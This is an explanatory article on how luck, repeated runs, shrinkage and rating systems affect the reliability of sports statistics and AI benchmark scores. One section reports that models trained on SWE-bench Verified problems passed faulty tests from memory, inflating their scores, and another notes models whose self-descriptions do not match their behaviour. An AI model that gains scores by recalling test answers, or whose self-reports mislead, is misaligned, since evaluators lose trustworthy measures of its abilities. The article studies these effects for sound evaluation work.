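stability = *L*/(*L* + *Y* + *I*)

Stability is the share of the variance, after removing the part due to chance, that comes from lasting differences between players. Franks and colleagues estimated *C* by drawing games at random from each team's season, with repeats allowed, recalculating the players' statistics from those games, and measuring how much the results varied.

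If there are no league-wide changes, the product of the two measures is *L*/(*L* + *I* + *C*), the ordinary correlation between seasons. A correlation of 0.4 could therefore come from a discrimination of 0.5 and a stability of 0.8, or from a discrimination of 0.8 and a stability of 0.5. More games per season would help in the first case by reducing the effect of chance. They would do little in the second case, where most of the problem is that the players or their situations change from season to season.

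Franks and colleagues examined 70 basketball statistics, and three-point percentage ranked worst for both discrimination and stability. Chance accounted for more than half of its variance within a season. It was unstable partly because it depends on how well teammates create open shots. Shrinking each player's percentage towards the player's career average improved both measures. Free-throw percentage discriminated rather poorly within a season but was much more stable, because nobody defends against a free throw, teammates can't help, and the skill lasts through ageing and injury.

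Rebounds, blocks and assists did well on both because they largely reflect a player's position. Tall centers get the rebounds and blocks. Among centers alone the numbers vary less, so the league-wide figures overstate how much a team can rely on these statistics when choosing between two centers.

The zip code of a player's birthplace would score a perfect 1 on both stability and discrimination. Franks and colleagues therefore suggest that coaches and analysts add a fourth criterion, relevance, which might be how well a statistic predicts wins. (Their third criterion, independence, is how much a statistic adds to the others.) In hockey, they found that Corsi statistics, which count all shot attempts, are more reliable than Fenwick statistics, which leave out blocked shots, but they acknowledge that Fenwick may still predict a team's performance better.

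A problem similar to the zip code problem has appeared in AI. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave models a questionnaire about themselves. Split-half reliability ranged from 0.927 to 0.995, which is high even by the standards of human personality tests, and the models' average answers barely changed from run to run. But the models' descriptions of themselves did not match how they behaved. The questionnaire measures self-description very well, but a user who wants to know what a model will do needs a different measure.

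### Ten runs of every task

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 AI papers and found that fewer than a quarter state whether the evaluation was run more than once.

Bjarnason and colleagues show how much a model's score can vary between runs. Their 60,000 runs consist of ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for each of 12 setups. The setups combine three models, two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points is the gap between a setup's best and worst scores across ten passes through the benchmark. One coding model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% in the simpler harness, but a tester who ran it once could have reported anything from 28.8% to 32.4%. Across the setups, the standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

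The scores varied at least as much with the temperature set to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely next word. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still changed the occasional word, and a small change can alter the rest of a run because everything an agent writes depends on what it has already written. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) while working on a fault in the Django web framework. In one run, it then planned to search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to look through the source more generally, searched the whole directory and fixed the fault.

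Testers need more runs to detect smaller differences between agents. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of each agent are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual level of significance. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes nine runs of each agent, and a difference of 1 point takes 36. A single run of each agent is therefore not enough to establish the improvements of 2 or 3 points that companies often announce.

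SWE-bench Verified is no longer considered a good test of the leading models, because of problems that more runs would not have revealed. The findings about randomness don't depend on the benchmark's quality, but they come from three models that were somewhat behind the leading ones.

### The luck of the questions

All ten runs used the same 500 tasks. Another 500 of the same kind might have suited one of the agents better, and repeating the original tasks can't show that. In the terms of *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), by Sida Wang of Meta, Bjarnason and colleagues measured prediction noise but not data noise. The variances of the two add up to the total:

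total variance = variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question

Which kind of noise matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Data noise is irrelevant if the tester cares only about the specific questions on the test, as with a driving test whose questions are all public or a list of famous unsolved problems. In most benchmarks, the questions represent a larger set, so both kinds of noise matter.

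A tester who compares two models can, however, cancel much of the data noise by giving both the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. Suppose one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's. The second student may simply have had an easier exam. If both had sat the same exam, that explanation would disappear. In symbols, the variance of the difference between models *A* and *B* is

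Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

and the covariance is positive when the models find the same questions hard. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. It costs nothing extra, since benchmarks already give every model the same questions. The tester only has to keep the result for each question, not just the total.

Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half of them. The last column gives the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level.

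| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing reduces data noise, and averaging reduces prediction noise. Each helps somewhat on its own but leaves the other kind of noise unchanged, so using both helps far more.

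Wang analyzed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when two similar models each answer a fraction *p* of *N* questions correctly, with one run each, the variance of the difference between their scores is usually about *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. This is half the variance for two models with unrelated results. Wang explains the rule with a theoretical distribution in which most questions are either almost always solved or almost always failed, and models of similar ability have similar chances on each question. Under this distribution, any remaining differences between two equally good models come from prediction noise.

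The data from Bjarnason and colleagues fit this fairly well. For a model that solves 30% of 500 tasks, the rule implies a standard deviation between runs of about 1.45 points, and the median in their data was 1.5. In the more elaborate harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 15.5% in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, those last two figures would have been about 0.5% and 88%. Wang's distribution gives 13% and 59%, which is much closer. Most tasks were either easy or very hard for the agent.

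The rule fails for multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing, and Wang tested it only on questions with right and wrong answers. Averaging over runs can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another is right 90% of the time. If a product takes many answers from the model and uses the most common one, it would score close to 100% with either model, despite the 30-point gap in their averages.

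### The 20 models again

Shared questions also change the estimate for the invented leaderboard, on which 20 models averaged 70% on 500 questions. The first estimate, a reliability of 0.53, was calculated as if each model had answered a different set of 500 questions. But the models all answered the same set, so if it happens to be easy, all 20 scores go up together and the spread between them stays the same.

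The variance of the difference between two of these models' scores is, by Wang's rule, 0.7 × 0.3/500, or 4.2 squared percentage points. Both models contribute equally to that difference, so each one's unshared noise has half the variance, 2.1. Skill then accounts for 6.9 of the observed variance of 9.0, so the reliability is 6.9/9.0, or about 0.77.

| | Separate questions assumed | Shared questions, by Wang's rule |
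|---|---|---|
| Chance variance in each score | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Variance left for skill | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Reliability | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Best estimate for a leader that scored 76% | 73.2% | 74.6% |
| Questions needed for a reliability of 0.8 | about 1,750 | about 610 |

With only 20 models, the reliability estimate is still uncertain, but its 95% range moves from about 0.2–0.8 to about 0.6–0.9, so the leaderboard is a good deal more trustworthy than it first seemed. But the estimate of 74.6% only places the leader relative to the other models. The leader's score on a new set of questions could be several points higher or lower if that set were easier or harder for all the models.

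The benefit of extra runs depends on how much of the remaining 2.1 is prediction noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from paired data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise, which makes its variance less than a quarter as large. If the ratio of variances here were exactly a quarter, prediction noise would account for about 1.7 of the 2.1 and data noise for 0.4. A second run of every question would then raise the reliability to about 0.85. Unlimited runs would raise it only to about 0.94, because the luck of which questions suit which model would remain. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that each repetition brings new luck of every kind, so it overestimates the gain from rerunning the same questions.

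### Agreement between tasks and agreement between models

The intraclass correlation is another way to express reliability, and works with any number of repetitions. It is

between-group variance/(between-group variance + within-group variance)

where the groups are whatever the tester measured repeatedly. If they are hitters, with many plate appearances each, the result is the reliability of a single plate appearance as a measure of hitters. The Hardball Times lists it with split-half correlation and Cronbach's alpha as another way to work out how far to shrink a player's record.

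Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend that AI researchers report the intraclass correlation next to accuracy, but they group results by task rather than by model. They gave one agent the same tasks up to 64 times and calculated the share of variance in its results that came from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. A high value means that the agent tends to solve a given task either every time or never. That is useful to someone who wants predictable behaviour, but it doesn't measure how reliably the benchmark separates models.

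The intraclass correlation between tasks doesn't measure how well a benchmark separates models, as two extreme cases show. Suppose 20 models all solve the same 350 of 500 questions in every run and fail the other 150. The correlation is 1 for every model, but all 20 get the same score. Now suppose that all the questions are equally hard, and that one model solves each of them 60% of the time and another 80% of the time. The correlation is 0 for both models, but after 500 questions we can be almost certain which is better.

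The intraclass correlation needs careful interpretation even as a measure of consistency. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o with web search solved 6.6% of the tasks and had an intraclass correlation of 0.304, while GPT-5 with search solved 44.2% and had 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues take the rise as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable. But the variance between attempts at the same task, calculated from their figures, is about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. By that measure GPT-4o was more consistent, because it failed almost every task on almost every attempt. Its correlation was low because its success rate hardly differed between tasks.

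The intraclass correlation can measure how well a leaderboard distinguishes models, but the tester has to treat the models as the groups. Anand makes the same point about earlier work on AI evaluation, which treated items as the things being measured and so gave little evidence of how well a benchmark distinguishes models.

Mustahsan and colleagues also give some practical advice on how to spend a limited budget. If *b* is the variance between tasks, *w* the variance between attempts, *n* the number of tasks and *T* the number of attempts at each, the variance of an agent's average score is

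*b*/*n* + *w*/(*nT*)

If the total number of attempts is fixed, the second term doesn't change, so it is best to use as many tasks as possible. If *b* is five times *w*, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. The gain is smaller when two models take the same tasks, because much of the variance between tasks then cancels. New tasks still help at least as much as repeated ones, so repetition is most useful when the tester has run out of tasks.

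### Errors that repeat

Like the subtraction, all of these methods count an error that never changes as skill, however often the tester repeats the test.

A repeated request to an AI model can return a saved copy of an earlier reply instead of a new one. When Anand asked AI judges to grade the same answers three times, 99.8% of the repeated requests at first returned such copies, because the service that passed on the requests had saved the replies to avoid doing the work again. This made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the problem only because each reply carried an identification number.

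A judge's preferences can have the same effect even when every grading is new. If one judge tends to like the style of a particular model, the judge will like it on the thousandth question too. With a single judge, Anand shows, the reliability of a benchmark approaches

*s*/(*s* + *j*)

as the number of questions grows, where *s* is the variance between systems and *j* the variance due to particular judges favouring particular systems. More questions do nothing to *j*. For MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that AI judges score, the limit was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with six current models.

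SWE-bench Verified is a clear case of a repeated error in a major benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers had examined 138 of the 500 problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve any of the 138 consistently in 64 runs. Some of the tests rejected correct repairs. One required a new function named get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that used any other name failed every time. A tester who looks only at the scores cannot distinguish such a problem from a very hard one.

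Such faults can distort the ranking, because some models had been trained on the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original repairs from memory, and OpenAI found that models trained on a problem were more likely to pass its faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a memory of when Django had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description left out. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the largest gap that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of one agent. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the variation between runs, but it doesn't remove points gained from memory.

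Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less evidence of memorized answers. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

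## Predicting the next result

Even on a benchmark with no faulty questions, the model in first place has probably had some good luck, so its next score will probably be lower, by an amount that depends on how reliable the scores are.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose a competitor's true skill is *d* points above the group mean and luck adds another *c* points. The analyst sees only the total, *d* + *c*, and has to decide what fraction *w* of it to count as skill. The error of the estimate is

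*w*(*d* + *c*) − *d* = *wc* − (1 − *w*)*d*

If skill has variance *t*² across the group, chance has variance *e*², and the two are independent, the average squared error is

*w*²*e*² + (1 − *w*)²*t*²

The first part comes from luck that the analyst mistakes for skill, and the second from real skill that the analyst ignores. The sum is smallest when *w* = *t*²/(*t*² + *e*²), which is the reliability. The best estimate is therefore

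estimate = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

For the leader of the invented 20-model leaderboard, which scored 76%, this gives 70 + 0.77 × 6, or about 74.6%, as before. That is also the best forecast of its score on another 500 questions of the same difficulty, because luck on those questions is as likely to hurt as to help. Shrinkage lowers the average squared error from *e*² to the reliability times *e*², a 23% reduction here.

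The derivation doesn't require a bell-shaped distribution of skill. *Regression to the Mean*, a set of lecture notes on sports statistics, assumes one and reaches the same formula through Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a belief with new evidence. The prior, or starting belief, is the distribution of talent across the league. Suppose a basketball player makes five out of five three-point shots. Nobody in the league makes close to 100% of such shots over a season, so the prior pulls the estimate far below 100%.

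Tango's rule of adding 74 average games to a baseball team's record is the same formula in another form. A record of *n* games has reliability *n*/(*n* + 74), so the estimate is

(*n* × observed winning percentage + 74 × league mean)/(*n* + 74)

The 74 is the chance variance of one game, 0.25, divided by the variance of true skill, 0.058².

Analysts get slightly different numbers because the spread of talent varies between periods. Paine calculates 67 games from seasons since 1998 in *How to Predict MLB Records From Early Results*, while FanGraphs' *Elo vs. Regression to the Mean* uses 70. Palmer's figures for the 2010s imply 81. The choice makes little difference. For a 100-win team, using 81 games instead of 67 changes the estimate by less than one win.

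When every model on a leaderboard has answered the same questions, shrinkage towards a single mean narrows the gaps between scores but keeps their order, because it moves every score the same proportion of the way to the mean. A lead of 2 points on the invented leaderboard becomes an estimated lead of 1.5. The order can change if some competitors have longer records than others, or if the analyst shrinks their scores towards different means.

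### Eighteen batters in 1970

In 1961 the statisticians James and Stein published an estimator that shrinks three or more averages at once and has a lower expected total squared error than the unadjusted averages, whatever the true values are. The proof assumes normally distributed errors of known, equal size. Many statisticians doubted that the improvement mattered in practice, and John Tukey told a meeting in 1972 that it would reduce the error by no more than ten percent.

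In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tested the method on 18 major league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They used only those 45 at-bats to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, a known star, because an extreme player is a hard case for shrinkage.

From the spread of the 18 averages, they estimated that chance accounted for 79% of the variance. They therefore moved every player about four fifths of the way to the group average of .265. These are five of the 18:

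| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

Efron and Morris transformed the batting averages to equalize their chance variance. On that scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. In terms of batting average, the typical error fell from about 65 points to 35. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players and worse for Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez.

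The formula for the error shows why shrinkage can reduce the total error while making some players' estimates worse. For a player whose true skill is *d* from the mean, the expected squared error is *e*² without shrinkage and *w*²*e*² + (1 − *w*)²*d*² with it. With *w* at 0.21, shrinkage does worse only if *d* is more than about 1.24 times *e*, the standard deviation of chance. Over 45 at-bats that is about 81 points, so shrinkage should worsen the estimates only for players with a true average above .346 or below .184. If skill follows a bell curve, fewer than one player in 50 is outside that range. Clemente hit .346 for the rest of the season, at the upper limit, and shrinkage made his estimate worse by only two points.

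Swoboda and Rodriguez were ordinary hitters whose early averages happened to be close to their later ones. Nobody could have known in April that they would be, and shrinkage was still the better way to predict both players' results.

The guarantee of a lower error applies only to the total. Efron and Morris calculated that, in the worst case, the expected squared error for one of 18 players could be 4.6 times as large with shrinkage as without. They proposed limiting how far shrinkage can move any estimate. A cap of 0.68 standard deviations of chance variation reduces the worst case to about 1.5 times while keeping 80% of the expected reduction in total error. This cap put Clemente at .351, very close to the truth. But it left Munson at .218, far from the .316 he went on to hit, and the total error was higher than with ordinary shrinkage. A looser cap brought the total error below that of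 ordinary shrinkage. An analyst who doesn't know in advance which players' extreme results reflect their skill has to choose between limiting the error for individual players and minimizing the total.

### A whole league of hitters

Eighteen players with the same number of at-bats are a simple case. Brown (2008), in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, ran a much larger test, using the first three months of the 2005 season to predict the last three for all 499 players with at least 11 at-bats in each half. The number of at-bats varied greatly between players, and the group included pitchers, who mostly hit badly because teams don't choose them for their batting.

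Brown compared several versions of empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the same data instead of assuming it in advance. The method of moments finds the variance of skill by subtraction, much as Tango did. Maximum likelihood chooses the mean and variance that make the observed averages most probable. The nonparametric version assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of skill. The table shows each method's squared error as a fraction of the raw average's, after subtracting the error caused by luck in the later results, which no method could predict.

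| Prediction | All batters, from 3 months | Non-pitchers, from 3 months | Pitchers, from 3 months | Non-pitchers, from 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group mean for everyone | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Method of moments | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.12 | not reported |
| Nonparametric | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| James–Stein | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

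The raw average was the worst predictor in every column. Even giving every player the same prediction was more accurate.

For all batters together, maximum likelihood did little better than the raw average. It gave the most weight to players with many at-bats, who tend to be good hitters. Because regular hitters are fairly similar in skill, the method estimated that skill hardly varied and moved almost everyone, pitchers included, to nearly the same average. A more elaborate Bayesian method with a harmonic prior failed in the same way. The nonparametric method did best because it partly separated the players with very low averages from the rest and pulled their averages up less.

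When Brown analysed pitchers and non-pitchers separately, the failure disappeared. Pitchers had averaged .153 in the first half and other players .255. Once the predictions used the right group mean for each player, the choice of formula mattered little, and predicting the group mean for every non-pitcher was almost as good as any other method. In simulations, the differences between the better methods varied enough that Brown doubted their order would hold in other seasons and was certain only that the raw average was worse.

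Shrinkage also helped more when the record was short. With one month of data, the best method had only 17% of the raw average's error, but with five months, the raw average predicted almost as accurately as the group mean.

### Estimating an AI model's accuracy from few answers

AI evaluators have a similar problem when a benchmark covers many topics with few questions on each. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of four small language models on individual topics, such as a sport or a branch of medicine. They drew small samples from datasets including MMLU, HellaSwag and MedMCQA, treated accuracy on the complete datasets as the true value, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

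The method shrinks each topic's raw accuracy towards the prediction of a regression fitted to the model's results on other topics. This prediction, which is separate for each topic, replaces the group mean in the formula. On average, the squared error was 30% lower than with raw accuracy and 20% lower than with the regression alone. The gains came mainly from topics with 15 questions or fewer. For larger topics the combined estimate was close to the raw accuracy, and on the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, where most topics are large, it was slightly worse. The most useful predictors in the regression were which model was answering and how confident it was. The subject of the questions added little.

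These models are far behind current ones, but small samples are still a problem because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The UK AI Security Institute developed a general method for such cases, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The evaluator fits one hierarchical model to questions, topics, broader domains and AI models. Each group's estimate then draws on data from similar groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. According to the institute's summary of *HiBayES*, the method also handles agent tasks that a model solved every time or never. The raw success rates for those tasks would be 100% or 0%, which few evaluators would accept as the true rates after ten attempts.

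In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, almost the same as the raw scores, because luck has little effect over so many questions. The overall estimate was about 65%, midway between the two domains, while the average over all questions would be about 78% because most of them tested reasoning. This gap depends on whether the evaluator wants the two domains to count equally, and has nothing to do with luck.

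Partial pooling can help most when samples are small, but that is also when a bad prior does the most harm. In the same example, the prior put the difference between the two domains at only a few percentage points, but the actual difference was 37. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior. With 20 questions in each domain, the same prior would have pulled the two scores almost together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what results a prior implies before using it.

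A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful, but it does not prove that the estimates are accurate, since a prior strong enough to outweigh the data would make them even more stable.

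### Priors from outside the test

An evaluator can also base the prior on something already known about the particular model. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) gave 20 reasoning models four sets of 30 competition mathematics problems. Each model attempted every problem 80 times with the usual random choice of words, and once in greedy mode, always picking the most likely next word. The researchers tested whether adding the greedy attempt as a prior would bring the ranking from a single ordinary run closer to the ranking from all 80.

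The prior made the single-run rankings more consistent on all four sets, reducing the standard deviation of their agreement with the full ranking by 16% to 52%. Average agreement also improved on three sets, but it got worse on the hardest, HMMT 2025, because models that did well in greedy mode less often did well in ordinary use there. When the researchers pooled all four sets, agreement fell from 0.87 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. Both the benefit and the harm soon faded with more runs, since the prior counted for a fixed number of answers. Hariri and colleagues advise checking on a small pilot sample that the two modes rank models similarly before using such a prior.

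Entrants in a competition at the NeurIPS 2026 conference had to predict whether an AI system would answer each question of an unseen benchmark correctly. They started with no graded answers and received up to 31. One entry, *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026), based the prior's average on millions of public benchmark answers and gave the prior the same weight as two graded answers.

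Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, instead asked Claude Opus 5.5 to guess the score. The prompt gave the system's name, a few public facts and some sample questions. After moving the guess a quarter of the way towards 50%, their predictor used

(correct answers + 4 × guess)/(number of answers + 4)

This is the 74-game rule with 4 in place of 74. The number can be much smaller because systems vary far more in accuracy on an unknown benchmark than baseball teams do in strength, so a few real answers outweigh the prior.

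On 277 cases from the competition's public benchmarks, the guess had a typical error of 17 percentage points, compared with 20 for always guessing 50%. It was as accurate as an estimate from four graded answers, though the 90% interval runs from 0 to 10 answers. On 400 newer cases, it was as accurate as an estimate from eight. Using the average accuracy on other public benchmarks was equivalent to having no graded answers, because that average gives almost no information about how hard a new benchmark is.

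On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, Claude's guesses explained 50% to 89% of the true differences between systems. Claude ordered pairs almost as accurately from the name alone (81.7% correct) as from the full description (82.0%). All of these systems and benchmarks came out before Claude's training data ended, so Claude may have been recalling published results.

In simulations, the benefit had almost disappeared after about seven graded answers. It was also much weaker for new material. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, Claude ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs of systems correctly than a rule that ranks newer systems higher, a difference within the margin of error. On eight other benchmarks not used in development, the guesses did not measurably change the predictor's overall score.

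### Is a new model a draw from the old ones?

The strongest objection to shrinkage is that the formula treats competitors as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the analyst has no reason to expect one to be better than another. This is false of a new frontier model, which its developer built later than the others, probably with more computing power, to beat them. Pulling its score towards the average of older models therefore seems to penalize it for being new.

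James and Stein's theorem is a partial answer, because it doesn't assume that the competitors are random draws from any population. Shrinkage lowers the expected total error even when the competitors have little in common. But a company that wants to buy one model doesn't care about the total error over 20 models, and the new model may be an outlier like Clemente, whose ability shrinkage underestimates.

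Exchangeability depends on what the analyst knows. If the analyst knows something that bears on skill, the prediction towards which the scores shrink should take it into account. Brown did this by separating pitchers from other players. For AI models, the obvious information to use is the developer, the model family and the release date. Luettgau and colleagues suggest using past experience with models from the same family or developer to set the prior.

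The choice of what to shrink toward can matter more than the amount of shrinkage. Suppose the leader on the invented leaderboard is the newest model from a strong developer. That developer's other models average 74%, and a line fitted to scores by release date predicts 77% for a model released now. Suppose also that true scores typically differ from either prediction by 1.5 points. Chance still has a variance of 2.1, so the reliability around these predictions is 1.5²/(1.5² + 2.1), or 0.52.

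| Shrink towards | Predicted score | Typical distance of true scores from it | Weight on the observed 76% | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 models | 70% | 2.6 points | 0.77 | 74.6% |
| The developer's models | 74% | 1.5 points | 0.52 | 75.0% |
| The trend over time | 77% | 1.5 points | 0.52 | 76.5% |

Shrinking scores toward the trend raises the leader's score, because 76% is slightly below what the trend predicts for such a recent model. A better prediction also gets more weight, since true scores lie closer to it.

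However, a trend line fitted to only 20 models with this much scatter would be uncertain by about 0.9 points at its newest end, where the evaluator needs it. The mean of three or four models from one developer is even less certain. Many new releases are also small, cheap models that nobody expects to beat last year's best. Shan and colleagues found that ranking by release date alone ordered only 64% of pairs correctly. A regression that also used the developer, the number of parameters and words such as "mini" or "pro" in the name ordered 74% correctly. For systems newer than Claude's training data, published scores on other benchmarks did best, at 83%.

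An evaluator should therefore shrink a new frontier model's score towards a prediction for comparable models released at about the same time. The model's own results elsewhere are probably the best guide to which models are comparable. Without those results, the average of all the models is a poor but usable substitute when the reliability is high. At a reliability of 0.77, a 4-point error in the mean changes the estimate by less than a point, compared with more than 3 points at 0.21, the reliability for Efron and Morris's batters.

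### When skill changes

All of these estimates treat true skill as fixed, but athletes improve, age and get injured. The Hardball Times estimated how fast skill changes from hitters' on-base percentages, the share of plate appearances in which they reach base. The correlation was 0.2506 between consecutive months and 0.2432 between months two apart. Luck lowers both figures about equally, so the difference between them reflects real change in skill. It implies a correlation of about 0.999 between hitters' true skill on one day and the next. At that rate, the correlation would fall to about 0.84 after a 180-day season and 0.69 after a year.

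If the spread of talent in the league stays constant, skill must also drift towards the mean. Otherwise the best players would be as likely to get better as to get worse, and the spread would keep growing. In an invented league of 11 hitters, because of this drift, forecasting the next 100 days required adding about 850 league-average plate appearances to a hitter's record, compared with 800 for forecasting the next day.

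Palmer concluded that regression to the mean in team records is simply luck, because teams with 90 wins declined the next year by almost exactly as much as in a simulation where strength never changed. This may slightly overstate the role of luck, because the simulation used a modern spread of skill, while the real records went back to 1901, when teams differed much more. Teams from that time should have kept more of their advantage if their strength hadn't changed, so some of the decline may have been a real loss of strength.

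The usual remedy is to give recent results more weight. Baseball Reference's *Marcel the Monkey Forecasting System* presents a method that Tango designed to use as little intelligence as possible. It combines three years of results, regresses them to the mean and adjusts for age. FanGraphs gives the weights as 100% for the latest season, 80% for the previous season and 60% for the season before that. If skill has not changed, discounting old results limits how accurate a rating can become. In FanGraphs' simulations of teams with constant strength, a rating that discounted old games never became more accurate than ordinary shrinkage based on 278 games, however many games the teams played.

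Under the same conditions, an AI model's old results stay as informative as new ones until its developer releases an update. After that, they are still evidence about the new version, but weaker evidence than they were about the old one. Suppose the old version's estimated score is 73%, with an error variance of 1.6, and this developer's updates usually add about 2 points, with a variance of 4. The prior for the new version is then 75%, with a variance of 5.6. If the new version scores 78% on 500 questions, with a chance variance of 2.1 as before, the weight on the new score is 5.6/(5.6 + 2.1), or 0.73, and the estimate is about 77.2%. If the company kept the same name for the new version, an evaluator who averaged the two scores would get 75.5%, which is too low.

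The size of past improvements may also be a poor guide to future ones. Shan and colleagues tested whether this kind of knowledge goes out of date by asking an older model, GPT-4.1, to compare systems released before and after its training data ended in June 2024. With each benchmark weighted equally, GPT-4.1 ordered 21 percentage points more pairs correctly than sorting by release date did for the earlier systems, but 4 points fewer for the later ones.

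## Head-to-head records and strength of schedule

Shrinkage corrects a record for luck, but not for the quality of the opponents. In the National Football League (NFL), each team plays some of its games against teams that finished in the same place in other divisions the year before. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2018) point out in *How Often Does the Best Team Win?* that this gives last year's best teams harder games and pulls their records towards .500. Similarly, a baseball team that wins half its play-off games has an average record, but FanGraphs notes that it has probably outplayed an average team, because all its opponents were good. An AI model that mostly meets strong rivals on Arena has the same disadvantage.

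### From win rates to strengths

The Bradley-Terry model corrects for the opponents. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If *d* is A's rating minus B's, then on the scale that chess players and Arena use,

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated side 10 to 1 odds in its favor. The odds depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change them. The Rasch model has the same form, with a question's difficulty in place of the opponent's strength.

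Suppose two AI models each win 60% of their votes, one against opponents rated 1400 and the other against opponents rated 1300. Solving the equation for *d* gives

*d* = 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4) ≈ 70

so the models' ratings are about 1470 and 1370. Their win rates are identical, but the first should beat the second 64% of the time. With 1,000 votes each, chance typically moves either rating by about 11 points, so the 100-point gap is very unlikely to be luck.

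Analysts have to account for each opponent separately instead of averaging the opponents' ratings. If the first model had split its votes evenly between opponents rated 1200 and 1600, their average would still be 1400, but a model rated 1470 would win only 57% of the time, compared with 60% against opponents all rated 1400.

The opponents' ratings are also unknown at the start, since they depend on the opponents' own opponents. Analysts therefore fit all the ratings together, choosing the set that makes the observed results most probable. With these ratings, each competitor's predicted wins, summed over the opponents it faced, equal its actual wins. A program can start with equal ratings, raise those of competitors that won more than predicted, lower those of competitors that won fewer, and repeat until the totals match.

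This procedure fails for a team that wins or loses all its games, as the New England Patriots (unbeaten) did in the 2007 regular season and the Detroit Lions (winless) did in 2008. No finite rating predicts 16 wins in 16 games, so the program would keep raising an unbeaten team's rating forever. A common remedy, which Arena describes for small samples, is to add a penalty for extreme ratings that works like shrinkage.

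### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo's rating system for chess uses the same win probabilities but revises the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* scales the rating change. If *K* is 32, a player rated 1470 who meets an opponent rated 1400 gains about 13 points for a win and loses about 19 for a defeat. These gains and losses balance if the player wins 60% of such games, so the update adjusts for strength of schedule.

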